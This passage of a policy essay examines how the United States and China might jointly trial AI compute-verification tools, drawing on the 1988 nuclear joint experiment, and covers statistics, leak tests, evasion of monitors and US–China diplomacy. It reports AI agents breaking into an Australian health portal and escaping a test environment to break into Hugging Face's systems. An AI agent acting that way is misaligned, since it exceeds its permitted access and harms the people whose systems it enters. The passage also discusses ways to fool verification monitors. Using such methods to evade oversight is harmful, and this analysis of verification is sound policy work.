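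Testing for false alarms takes even more sessions, because honest work is so much more common than cheating. If 100 of 10,000 sessions under a real agreement were violations, a tool that catches 95% of violations and has a 5% false alarm rate would raise 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so 84% of its alarms would be wrong. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would raise about ten false alarms, and about 90% of its alarms would be right. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest sessions with no false alarms.

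The total is 3,744 sessions, or 26 days of continuous running at each site. The Soviet staff spent longer than that in Nevada for one explosion. Violations would make up a fifth of the sessions, far more than anyone expects in real life. Teams that knew this might treat every odd reading as suspicious, so they should fix their alarm levels during calibration.

These calculations do not apply when each side attacks the other's tools, because attackers look for weak points rather than sampling at random. The referee should report which attacks each side tried, how long each attack took and whether it worked. A tool that survived would have resisted only the attacks that a government was willing to reveal. Cankaya points out that a cheat can rehearse in secret on a copy of the equipment, and an intelligence agency that had found a reliable trick would have good reason not to reveal it in a joint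 test.

### Protecting models and chips

The simplest way to protect secrets is to keep them out of the test. The referee can use public models, as OpenMined did in its first test with Anthropic, and older commercial chips that both countries already own. Neither government then risks exposing a valuable model or its latest chip design. But tools that work on an old chip may not work on a new one, so each country would eventually have to allow them on some of its current hardware.

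The risk of leaking commercial secrets also depends on the choice of instruments. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), which summarizes a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, notes that sensors measuring power or other physical signals give a coarse picture of a datacenter's work. That makes them less accurate but less likely to leak secrets.

A trial should also test for leaks, because the White House called CORRTEX nonintrusive in 1988 without publishing any evidence that outsiders could check. In each of 20 sessions, the referee could toss a coin to decide which of two models to run. Experts would then try to identify the model from the data the visitors' instruments had sent out. If nothing leaks, they should get about ten right. They would get 15 or more right by luck only about one time in 50, so a score that high would be a strong sign of a leak.

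The host's experts could try to guess the host's secrets from their own copy of everything the instruments sent. The visitors should not do the guessing, since they could fail on purpose to make their instruments look harmless. But the visitors might know a better way to read the data than the host's experts do, as the Livermore analysis of the Black Sea warhead measurements showed.

The referee would also have to keep the users' requests secret, because anyone with the exact requests could re-run them on public models, compute the hashes and see which model matched.

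### Inspecting the instruments

The 1988 teams put much effort into checking equipment. The National Archives lists records on weighing the rack and canister for the Nevada test and on the design of an anti-intrusiveness device. The two sides did not settle their argument over that device during the joint tests, so states running an AI trial should settle such questions before shipping any instruments.

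Both sides need to believe that an instrument measures what it should and sends out nothing else. To help establish this, the visitors could send ten identical copies. The host picks nine at random to take apart and installs the tenth unopened, which gives it less chance to alter that copy. The visitors keep watch over the installed copy. If the visitors have rigged one of the ten, the host has a nine in ten chance of taking it apart. British and Norwegian designers used a similar idea for their information barrier.

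Opening a device will not reveal every trick, particularly in a complex chip, so Cankaya relies on joint inspection only for very simple parts such as glass splitters. The AViD summary suggests publishing sensor designs so that anyone can look for ways the sensors could send out extra information. After the trial, any instrument that has stored the host's data should stay with the host or be destroyed in front of both teams.

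### Agreeing on success and handling disputes

Lucid's targets are a useful starting point for a joint trial. Its estimate of compute from power readings must be within 10% of known values. The system must detect chips moved without permission and network traffic above an approved level, and Lucid must fix every serious security flaw the attackers find. A joint trial would also need to set a required detection rate, because otherwise the two governments could argue over whether nine detections out of ten counted as success.

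The two states would also need a procedure for handling individual alarms. A mismatch between a record and its re-run may come from cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that changed one bit of memory. Cankaya argues that the system will not deter cheats who can always blame a malfunction, and that false accusations will wreck the agreement if inspectors treat every fault as cheating. He wants the two sides to agree on steps for sharing more information until they can tell what caused the mismatch.

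In a trial, the referee could plant innocent faults, such as a loose cable or a wrong software version, among the violations to test whether the teams can tell them apart. *If you can't trust then verify* suggests that a neutral third party's computer could examine disputed work. The trial would also have to limit unexplained faults in the visitors' equipment because, as Cankaya notes, a device can leak one bit of secret information each time it is made to fail deliberately.

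### Publishing the results

Both states have to promise to publish the results before the trial, when neither knows who will be embarrassed. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, about 40 researchers found 139 new ways to break AI systems in a two-day US government exercise, and the government never released the results. That study was domestic, but the US government also withheld the data from the 1988 experiment.

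The safest arrangement is for the referee to hold the data and publish it on a fixed date unless both governments object. Neither government could then block publication alone or blame the other for blocking it. The report should give every session's verdict alongside the correct answer so that outsiders can recalculate the rates.

Successful attacks are harder to handle, because publishing the details could teach others how to cheat. The referee could announce immediately that an attack worked but withhold the details for an agreed period, such as six months, while engineers repair the flaw. If they can't repair it, people deciding whether to rely on the tool need to know that too.

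### Governments, companies or a third country?

Only governments could run the full trial, because only they can admit foreign specialists to sensitive sites and order intelligence agencies to attack the verification tools. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends setting up a verification project in one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories, which supplied the American scientists in 1988, and working with similar projects in other countries. It names a British project as a possible partner. A partnership with a Chinese project would be much harder to arrange. Government control can also delay a trial and keep its results secret, as it did in 1988.

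Companies could probably move faster than states, and they own most of the relevant chips and expertise. According to *If you can't trust then verify*, the glass-splitter design would work between rival companies as well as rival states. Amodo reports that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. But companies also find it hard to cooperate. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed that year to stress-test each other's public models. They did not reach an agreement even though both are American companies under the same laws and anyone could already use the models.

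A trial between companies would also not test verification against the hardest opponent, a government. Baker and colleagues are concerned with a country whose government, chipmakers and cloud companies work together to deceive inspectors. Harack thinks existing secure chips are probably adequate for commercial models, but would not rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China.

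Holding the early rounds in a third country would be much easier politically, because neither rival would have to open a building at home and the referee would control the site. Harack and his Oxford colleagues have proposed a permanent neutral datacenter that both sides would oversee, where a host's records could be checked without revealing them. But a neutral site would not reproduce the host's home advantage. In a real inspection, the host would own the building and power supply and employ the staff, and could make the visitors' work difficult in small ways, as the British hosts did to the Norwegian team in 2010.

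It is probably best to run most of the 3,744 sessions in a third country, where the statistics will be just as good, and repeat a smaller number in the United States and China. The sessions in the third country would show whether the tools work. The repeat sessions would test things that a neutral laboratory cannot, such as whether customs officers let the instruments through, whether the host's security staff allow visitors near the cables, and whether the tools still work in a building their owners do not control.

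## What are the strongest objections to the 1988 model?

A joint trial could go as planned and still bring an AI agreement no closer. The negotiators of 1988 already had a signed limit on the size of nuclear tests, and the rock at the test sites stayed the same from year to year. Some of the objections below apply only to a badly designed trial, but others would remain even if every verification tool passed.

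### Nobody has agreed on a limit

In 1988 the instruments only had to determine whether an explosion exceeded 150 kt, a limit both governments had said for twelve years that they were observing. AI has no equivalent limit, and Washington and Beijing do not coordinate on AI regulation, standards or enforcement, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

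A numerical limit would also need a definition of what it limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), eventually got one in its 1990 protocol, which treats explosions at a test site as a single test and adds up their yields if they happen within a tenth of a second and inside a circle 2 km across. Without this rule, a host could have fired two 150 kt devices side by side and called them two lawful tests.

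Training needs a similar rule, because no instrument can determine whether two stages of work count as one training run. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations to train a model and later uses another 4 × 10^25 to improve it. Under a limit of 10^26 operations per training run, this is a violation only if the two stages count as one run.

A trial could still be useful, because much of the work is the same whatever the rule is. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors must always establish which models, data and code the chips used before they apply any test. A tool that correctly reports both figures in the example would help under either definition.

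Another reply is that some rules on chips already exist. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests trying out verification tools on American export controls first, where they would be useful immediately, and adapting them later for international agreements. This would test the technology, but because export controls are imposed by one country on another, success would not show that China would accept the same tools at home.

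The objection holds only for accuracy, because without a limit, a trial can measure a tool's errors but can't show whether they are small enough. If the limit is 10^26 operations and the largest honest training runs use 10^25, a tool that can be wrong by a factor of three is good enough. If developers train up to the limit, the same tool will cause constant disputes, as errors of a factor of two did over Soviet tests.

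The United States and China could each declare, without a treaty, that they will observe a provisional limit for the length of the trial. Washington and Moscow made similar declarations in 1976. No agreement ever used the results of the earlier joint trials that began without a limit, so setting one first is probably worth a lot of diplomatic effort.

### A host can rewrite software but not rock

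A datacenter's owner can change what inspectors measure, whereas nobody at a nuclear test site can change how a shock wave travels through granite. The owner chooses the chips' software, voltage and number format, and also writes the records that inspectors check. A monitor that passes its trial could therefore fail after a later software update.

But the host of a nuclear test also had plenty of freedom, because it controlled everything in the hole. The position of the device in its canister could badly distort a CORRTEX reading, and van der Vink and Paine report that differences in the materials inside the canister could add errors of 20–30%.

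The 1990 protocol therefore restricted what a host could build. It defined standard layouts for the canister, pipes and cables. If a test that the visitors wanted to measure included several explosions, the canisters had to be at least 50 m apart. For tests above 35 kt, the two sides had to agree on verification before the host could fire two within two seconds of each other, or fire one in a cavity larger than 20,000 cubic metres (the volume of a sphere about 34 m across).

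If the host wanted an unusual layout for a test above 50 kt, the visitors could demand a "reference test", an explosion in a standard layout that they could measure with cables. By comparing the seismic signals from the two explosions, they could estimate the yield of the unusual test without knowing how its layout had affected the shock wave near the device. For example, if the cable measurement for the reference test was 100 kt and the unusual test had a seismic magnitude 0.1 higher, they would estimate the unusual test at about 134 kt, because that difference corresponds to a factor of about 1.34 in Sykes's formula for Shagan River.

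An AI agreement could borrow both ideas by specifying which software versions and number formats the host may use, and by letting visitors demand a reference job of known size on the same machines. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected that it would be hard to recognise a chip's work from its power use if a well-resourced state tried to disguise it. They thought recognition might be feasible if the host gave temporary access to its code, because inspectors could then record correctly labelled examples.

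Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would take away some of the host's choices. Network messages contain fields whose exact values don't matter, such as padding and some port numbers, and a cheat could hide data in them or in the timing of the messages. The device would overwrite these fields and re-time the messages. Some of the new values have to be unpredictable, or hackers could hijack the connection, so the two sides would generate them together using a digital coin toss that neither can rig.

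The comparison fails because AI software changes too quickly. Under the protocol, a host that moved a planned test by more than one minute of latitude (about 1.9 km) had to let the visitors reconsider whether to monitor it. If they chose to monitor it, the host had to wait at least 180 days. AI companies could not freeze their software for six months each time they wanted to change it.

However, inspectors can re-run a computing job, which they cannot do with an explosion. If a host changes its software in a way that alters the results, the re-run will not match the record. The objection is therefore much more damaging to tools that infer computing work from power use than to recomputation. A trial could let each host change its software between sessions, within agreed rules, and record how quickly each tool's performance declines.

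### Hidden datacenters

A state that planned to cheat could comply fully at its declared site and train its forbidden model at another site the instruments don't cover.

CORRTEX could not detect secret explosions either, but this mattered much less for a 150 kt limit than it would have for a complete ban. Van der Vink and Paine note that seismic stations around the world readily detect and identify explosions of that size. The visitors needed CORRTEX only to measure explosions that everybody knew about. No worldwide network detects large training runs, so this objection is much stronger for AI than it was in 1988.

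Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings, because only a few companies can make advanced chips. Inspectors would record each chip when it left the factory, or at a first inspection, then track it with cameras or signed location reports. They would have to monitor even fairly small sites. A site with 5,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% utilisation, would need 579 days to reach 10^26 operations. Twenty such sites working together could do it in 29 days if the links between them caused no delay, or in 58 days if slow links halved their speed.

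Many chips can end up outside the United States and China, as recent trade shows. Pao (2026), in *Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks*, describes a New York Times investigation of Aivres, a Californian server maker owned by a blacklisted Chinese company. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported more than $3 billion worth of computers with Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia, where they served Chinese customers including ByteDance and Alibaba. At an assumed price of $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server's price, that is about 60,000 chips. A trial with one site in each country would provide no information about these chips.

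A location check also would not show who was using the chips. In November 2026 the US government issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). Enforcing such rules requires identifying a customer who may be thousands of kilometres from the chip.

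The Aivres case is also mildly encouraging, because trading large numbers of chips leaves records, and reporters pieced this trade together from shipping records, company documents and contracts. The two governments could test this kind of search separately from the instruments. A referee could take the sales records and inventories for 100,000 chips, secretly remove 500 chips from the inventories, and see whether each side's analysts notice. But this would test only bookkeeping in a supply chain that both sides can see, so it would not show whether the analysts could find chips that a state had made in secret.

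A successful trial at declared sites would therefore support only the claim that a known datacenter is doing what its owner says. A treaty would also need evidence about hidden datacenters. The best tools for that may be chip records and intelligence work, which rivals are unlikely to test fully with each other.

### Backdoors and stolen models

China's main worry is the chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for exported chips to carry tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors.

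The dispute continued in July 2026, when Beijing denounced a plan to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the annual US defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The bills before Congress included the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks for exported AI chips.

This is a problem for testing tools on export controls first. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* classes location checks based on signal delay as "not invasive", but a Chinese datacenter owner might see a foreign server querying its chips on behalf of a government that wants to restrict them. A chip that reports its location is very different from one that outsiders can switch off, but the owner can't easily confirm which kind it has. The more Washington uses these features to enforce its own rules, the harder it may be to persuade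 Beijing to accept them in a shared agreement.

The fear of backdoors is reasonable even if Nvidia has never installed one. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of methods for checking chips, which found that no single method gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker. Such an attacker could corrupt a circuit design the chipmaker bought from another company, or replace a piece of silicon inside the finished package. A software update could not fix either.

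American officials worry more about their companies' models. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the parameter values set by training, can run the model. Pao lists stolen intellectual property among the American concerns on the draft agenda for talks with China, along with distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of someone else's. Scher and Thiergart list protecting weights from theft among the tasks that need to start early. They also note that the United States may not need an agreement while export controls and strong security preserve its lead. American officials therefore have a particular reason to be wary of allowing foreign equipment into datacenters.

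Verification equipment would probably be a poor way to steal weights. At Cankaya's estimated rate for hidden leaks, 1 kilobit per second, copying a 2-terabyte model would take about 500 years, but copying a ten-page description of a new training method, at roughly 30,000 characters, would take four minutes. The secrets most at risk are ideas, and possibly the layout and security of the building, which visitors can remember.

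Simple instruments reduce these risks. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early ones were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets. For the same reason, glass splitters would suit a joint trial better than complex chips.

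Leaks about how to evade verification are harder to prevent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that work on verification could guide people who want to evade it. If governments attacked each other's tools in a trial, both would learn which attacks work, even if the referee kept the details from everyone else. But engineers would also learn what to repair, and a determined state could probably find many of the flaws without the trial.

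The objection rules out a trial whose result depends on trusting one side's chips. It is much weaker against a trial that uses public models, older hardware and simple external instruments. A real agreement would still have to protect valuable models, and a trial without secrets could not prove that the agreement would do so.

### A trial could replace a limit

Some American officials in the 1980s welcomed verification experiments as a way to delay a test ban. A government or company that dislikes limits on AI could do the same by funding pilots for years and citing each unsolved problem as a reason to wait. Chinese and American researchers have increased their joint work on AI governance, according to China Focus, while their governments remain far from common rules. The researchers may only be doing what they can in a bad political climate, but a strategy of delay could produce the same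 pattern.

Doubt about the other side is already a stated reason for not acting. Cankaya and colleagues quote US Vice President JD Vance, who said when asked about pausing dangerous AI development that he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too. Reliable verification would answer that concern, but it might not change the policy, as Bush's conduct after 1990 showed.

No AI limit is close to agreement today, so a defender can say that a trial would not delay one. That defense would fail as soon as either government made a serious proposal. It would be safer to agree on commitments before the trial, when neither side knows how the tools will perform.

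The history of nuclear testing shows why commitments to further negotiation should include dates. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty obliged both countries to keep negotiating towards an end to all underground tests, but it set no deadline. They carried out about 500 more underground explosions between the start of the treaty's 150 kt limit and its ratification.

By contrast, the American law of September 1992 stopped US tests until 1 July 1993, allowed at most 15 over the next three and a half years, and banned them after 31 December 1996 unless another country tested after that date. Anyone who wanted to continue testing beyond 1996 now had to persuade Congress to change the law, whereas previously supporters of a ban had to persuade the government to stop. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996, three months before the deadline, although the end of the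 Cold War and pauses in Russian and French testing had also made it easier to negotiate.

Before an AI trial, the two governments could make four commitments:

1. They will observe a provisional limit while the trial runs.
2. The trial will end after 18 months, even if some tools are unfinished.
3. Within six months of that date, each government will adopt the rules that the successful tools can support, or publish its reasons for refusing.
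4. Inspectors will start counting chips at declared sites straight away.

Deadlines would do the most to prevent delay. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready, so governments can begin before the instruments are perfect. But deadlines also put pressure on officials to approve a weak tool, which is another reason to fix the pass marks in advance.

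A government could still break any of these promises, but it would have to do so publicly. If it refused to make any of them, critics would have good reason to suspect that it wanted the trial instead of a limit.

### Will the results still be valid?

The threshold treaty entered into force more than 16 years after it was signed and 27 months after the second joint explosion. AI chips and training methods change within a few years, so a trial's results could be out of date before negotiators finish an agreement.

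Part of this problem is that the limit itself can become outdated. Suppose that developers need half as much compute each year to produce a model of a given ability. A model that once took 10^26 operations would take about 2 × 10^25 after 27 months and roughly 10^21 after 16 years. A meter could still count the operations accurately, but the limit would no longer stop anyone from building that model. The 150 kt limit also lost much of its military importance during the wait for ratification. Better verification can't prevent this, so negotiators would need a way to revise the limit.

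The trial's findings about the tools would age at different rates, as the table estimates.

| Finding | Would it hold for new chips and methods? |
|---|---|
| Random sampling catches false records at the predicted rate | Yes, because the mathematics does not depend on the hardware |
| Visitors can bring in instruments and work in the host's building | Yes, while political relations allow it |
| Optical splitters give both sides the same data | Probably, but faster links would need new tests |
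| Re-run jobs match the original records | Only after engineers adapt the software to each new chip |
| Power patterns reveal hidden training | Probably not without new recordings |
| Slow links prevent large training runs | Less and less, as training over slow links improves |

The 1990 protocol addressed a milder version of this problem, since a country could open a new test site where nobody had calibrated the seismometers. It required the host to give 12 months' notice and applied the special rule for years with few large tests separately to the new site for its first five years.

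An AI agreement could treat each new chip model like a new test site. Before a company installed thousands of the new chips, it would lend a few to the referee, who would repeat the trial on them. Repeating the trial would be practical, unlike repeating nuclear explosions, because it would need only 26 days of running time. But 12 months' notice would be far too long, because chipmakers release new models every year or two. The agreement would probably have to let companies install the chips first and accept weaker verification until the repeat trial was complete.

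A single trial would therefore be much less useful for AI than the joint explosions were for the testing treaty. The two countries would need a permanent programme, with staff and equipment ready for each generation of chips. They would also need to review the rules perhaps once a year, more often than the 1974 treaty's five-year terms would have required.

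## Would the United States and China run such a trial?

The United States and China probably won't run such a trial soon. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026 and set up regular talks on AI. They have agreed to exchange views, to warn each other of serious incidents and, according to the United States, to keep humans in charge of military decisions. None of this requires foreign instruments in a datacenter, and neither government mentioned verification in the passage on AI that it published after the September summit.

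### What the governments agreed in September

The two countries had talked about AI before. The Chinese state television programme *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (CCTV News, 2026) traces the talks to a 2023 meeting between Xi and Joe Biden, which led to a session in Geneva in May 2024. That November the two presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024), Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country had been about to hand that decision to AI, and he called the principle "a good place to start".

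In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume government talks on AI. The first talks took place in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met China's He Lifeng for eight hours in New York.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and both governments published the results. The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), sets up an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints beside it, is almost identical, but it sets the exchange for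 "by" November and uses Trump's preferred name for AI, "super intelligence". The White House said both leaders had agreed to use that name, though the Chinese text still uses "AI".

Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. American officials had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) says the two sides had not settled who would decide when a threat was serious enough, and that Beijing did not want Washington to define it alone. Huxiu described the incident channel in late September as still a concept, but Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told Chinese television that he understood it was already running.

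One incident shows the need for such a channel. CNN reported in September that an American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the ship's cargo as nuclear weapons parts bound for Iran, and American forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report. Huxiu's commentator noted that the New York talks began two days after the story broke, but neither government has linked the talks to the story.

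However, governments can only use a warning channel to report incidents they know about. In June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government health data portal. According to CCTV News, OpenAI noticed in August and told Australia on 10 September. If a company takes two months to discover an incident, its government can't report it any sooner.

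### Did the November session take place?

Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that Trump's next meeting with Xi, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

Xi and Trump met on 19 November. According to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Trump listed superintelligence, along with agriculture and energy, as an area for more cooperation. The account does not mention verification, a session of the AI dialogue or an agreement on military AI.

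The account of the military agreement comes from Bessent, who described it on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him at length, but he did not mention a dialogue session or verification either. Officials may have met without announcing it, or counted the presidents' conversation as the exchange due that month. It is unclear from the public evidence whether the session took place.

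Bessent also described the military agreement in two ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". The first description would cover a drone choosing its route, while the second might cover only an attack.

The tools in a compute trial would not help check either version. Recomputation could confirm that a particular model recommended a strike, but not whether an officer had thought about the recommendation before approving it. Neither country is likely to let the other examine those records anyway. So the one restraint on AI that the leaders have reportedly agreed to gives them little reason to test compute verification.

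### What Washington wants

The Trump administration sees limits on AI mainly as a threat to the American lead. After the September summit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails for that reason. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, supported dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Bessent said a technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

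A two-country trial need not conflict with Kratsios's position, since the United States could take part without accepting an international regulator or a permanent limit. But the trial would be worth running only if US officials believed that they might one day need to restrain AI development and would then need to know whether China was doing the same.

One reason to believe this is that the race is close. Huxiu cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by 39 points on a chatbot ranking, enough to win about 55% of head-to-head comparisons. The ranking reflects which answers users prefer, so it may understate the American lead on harder work. But if the lead is small, Washington can't rely on it for safety, and an agreement that binds both countries becomes more attractive.

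Export controls make compute verification an awkward subject. Before the September talks, Greer said that chip controls were not on the agenda. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes a similar choice in May, when the two governments created a trade board for "non-sensitive goods" that excluded AI and advanced chips. Avoiding chips has probably helped the talks survive, but a discussion of compute verification would soon bring them up, because inspectors would want to know how many chips each country has.

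The controls would still leave room for a small trial. Nvidia's H200 remains the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get with a licence, according to Bessent. It is also the chip in Amodo's pilot and in Kimpson's power experiment, so researchers in both countries could use the same hardware. Instruments shipped to China might need their own licences. Washington's November restrictions on remote access could also complicate a trial in a third country if Chinese engineers needed to use newer chips there.

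The dispute over distillation is harder to separate from verification. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models through distillation. Beijing responded and still came to the talks 12 days later. But a tool that confirms what data a model was trained on could also produce evidence of distillation. American officials might welcome that evidence, while the accused companies would have good reason to keep the tool out of their datacenters.

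### What Beijing wants

Xi's call to keep AI under human control is the clearest sign of Chinese interest in verification, though it is far from a request for verification. Chinese state media have also openly discussed losing control of AI. The television programme covered OpenAI's intrusion in Australia and another case in which the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. It also quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who argued that rivals can cooperate on this, as they did to prevent nuclear war, because no country wants AI to take over.

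These cases involve an American company, so they also give Beijing a convenient way to criticize a rival. They show that Beijing is willing to discuss the danger in public, but not that it would open a Chinese datacenter to reduce it.

Equal treatment matters a great deal to Beijing. Both leaders have said they want a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Huxiu reports that China applied the same principle to the incident channel. A trial with one site in each country and the same rules at both would fit that principle much better than American location checks on exported chips, which Beijing already suspects of hiding backdoors.

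A full agreement would be much harder for China than a trial. Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is "probably many years behind" and says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. American officials could learn from an honest inventory of Chinese datacenters whether he is right, and use the answer to tighten export controls. Chinese leaders might reasonably want some protection against that before allowing an inventory. A trial on 16 ordinary commercial chips would reveal almost nothing about China's total supply, which is another reason to keep it small.

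Beijing also disagrees with Washington about where talks should lead. A foreign ministry spokesman said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, though he called dialogue with the United States "an important pathway" (Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026)). China Economic Net's commentary *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) urged the two countries to assess risks together, handle sudden dangers and help build global rules, but did not mention verification. Kratsios would probably accept the first two proposals and reject the third.

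Other Chinese experts have mostly welcomed the talks as a way to manage the relationship. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized" (*China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), from a Fudan University centre, says the May summit made the discussion of AI more pragmatic. The Safe AI Forum paper, by Chinese and Western researchers, goes further and calls for joint work on verification itself.

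### Should verification research come first?

Supporters of early research argue that governments should not wait for an agreement, because verification tools take too long to build. Lucid expects its trial of two servers to take 18 months, and a tamper-resistant meter in a chip could take years. If a serious accident persuaded both presidents to limit large training runs next spring, they could sign a limit within weeks, but neither could check that the other was keeping it.

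In July 2026, the policy analysts MacCarthy and Schonander took a more cautious position, favouring a modest exchange of technical practice and opposing arms-control talks. Their approach is close to what the governments have since chosen, and it avoids asking officials who can't discuss export controls to negotiate over access to datacenters. Huxiu's commentator thinks the separation is deliberate and describes the incident channel as a way to manage collisions but not the race itself.

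The modest approach is more likely to survive a downturn in US–China relations, and a failed attempt at arms control could end the existing talks. However, even an exchange of testing methods raises a question of verification. If a Chinese company reports that its new model refused every request for help with a biological weapon, American officials may know exactly how the test works and still not know whether the company released the model it tested. Chinese officials would have the same doubt about an American result.

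Secure enclaves like those OpenMined has used between willing partners could show which model was tested. The two governments could therefore try a small piece of verification within their exchange on testing, without agreeing to any limits. This trial would leave training compute and hidden datacenters for later, but it would answer a question that is likely to come up under Bessent's agenda.

The two camps disagree mainly about what should be on the official agenda. Researchers can build verification tools and try to defeat them while diplomats discuss incidents, if neither government forbids it. The case for caution is much weaker when applied to a university experiment than to a demand for inspections at the next summit.

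### Who could start?

Universities and nonprofits are the most plausible first sponsors, and they could begin without visiting each other. For example, laboratories in Shanghai and California could each run the same public model on an H200, record a few hundred jobs and send the records to the other to re-run. If all 300 jobs in a sample matched, the failure rate would probably be below about 1%. If some did not, the engineers would learn which hardware or software differences had caused the mismatches.

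This would test only the part of verification that needs no access to a rival's building, but the results would still be useful. Cankaya's system depends on exact replay, and two independent teams would provide better evidence for it than one designer's demonstration. The teams could then exchange sealed instruments and repeat the work with a referee.

Permission is probably a bigger obstacle than money. At $50,000 a chip, the price assumed earlier for newer hardware, 16 chips in each country would cost a total of $1.6 million, plus the cost of staff, security and professional attackers. Permission would be especially hard to get in China, where a university would be unwise to share equipment with Americans against the government's wishes. The private seismic project of 1986 had a Soviet sponsor with access to Gorbachev, and a Chinese university would probably need someone similar. On the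 American side, publishing the designs first would help, because US export rules generally do not restrict published technology.

Companies have better engineers and far more chips, but they are less likely to start a trial with a foreign rival. Their record of cooperation is mixed even at home. Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's public models in 2025 and published the results, but in 2026 they narrowly failed to agree on a new round of stress-testing. Compute verification would require more from them, since a company would have to let a competitor's equipment record traffic from its chips. An American company would find it especially hard to justify working with one of the six Chinese companies that the US government has accused of copying.

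Two American companies could instead test the equipment on each other, and two Chinese companies could do the same. Each country would then have some experience with the equipment before it had to rely on it to check the other, as American scientists had with CORRTEX before they took it to Kazakhstan. But success between companies under one government would not show that rival states would accept the equipment.

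The governments could help with little effort by telling universities that such work is allowed and issuing licences for the instruments. Each would also need to name an official researchers could call when customs stopped a crate. None of this would commit either country to a limit, or even to a joint trial.

### How 2026 compares with 1987

Trump and Xi meet often enough that access to the leaders is not the obstacle to a trial. They have met more often in 2026 than Reagan and Gorbachev did in 1987, when there was one summit. On the day of their Shenzhen meeting, they also held talks with Vladimir Putin that covered nuclear arms, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

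In 1987, however, the leaders had a specific purpose for the experiment. The United States had accused the Soviet Union of breaking a numerical limit, which the Soviet Union denied, and both governments could see how measuring an explosion together might help. A joint trial of compute meters would not settle the American accusation of September 2026, which was about copying models. No agreement between the United States and China sets a measurable limit on that.

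The people in charge are different too. The 1988 experiment was arranged by negotiators who worked full time on nuclear testing, with weapons scientists advising them. Bessent and He have to negotiate over AI alongside tariffs and rare earths. Their involvement gives AI powerful sponsors, but it also means that any trade dispute could disrupt the AI talks.

Those quarrels could easily outlast a trial. In September the two leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, while even Lucid's small project needs 18. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes the presidents holding hands and briefly hugging, but also continuing disputes over AI chips. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said that new American chip curbs and shifting politics in Washington could test the relationship. Reagan and Gorbachev also had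 serious disputes, but they had just signed a missile treaty with on-site inspection when their ministers agreed to the joint explosions.

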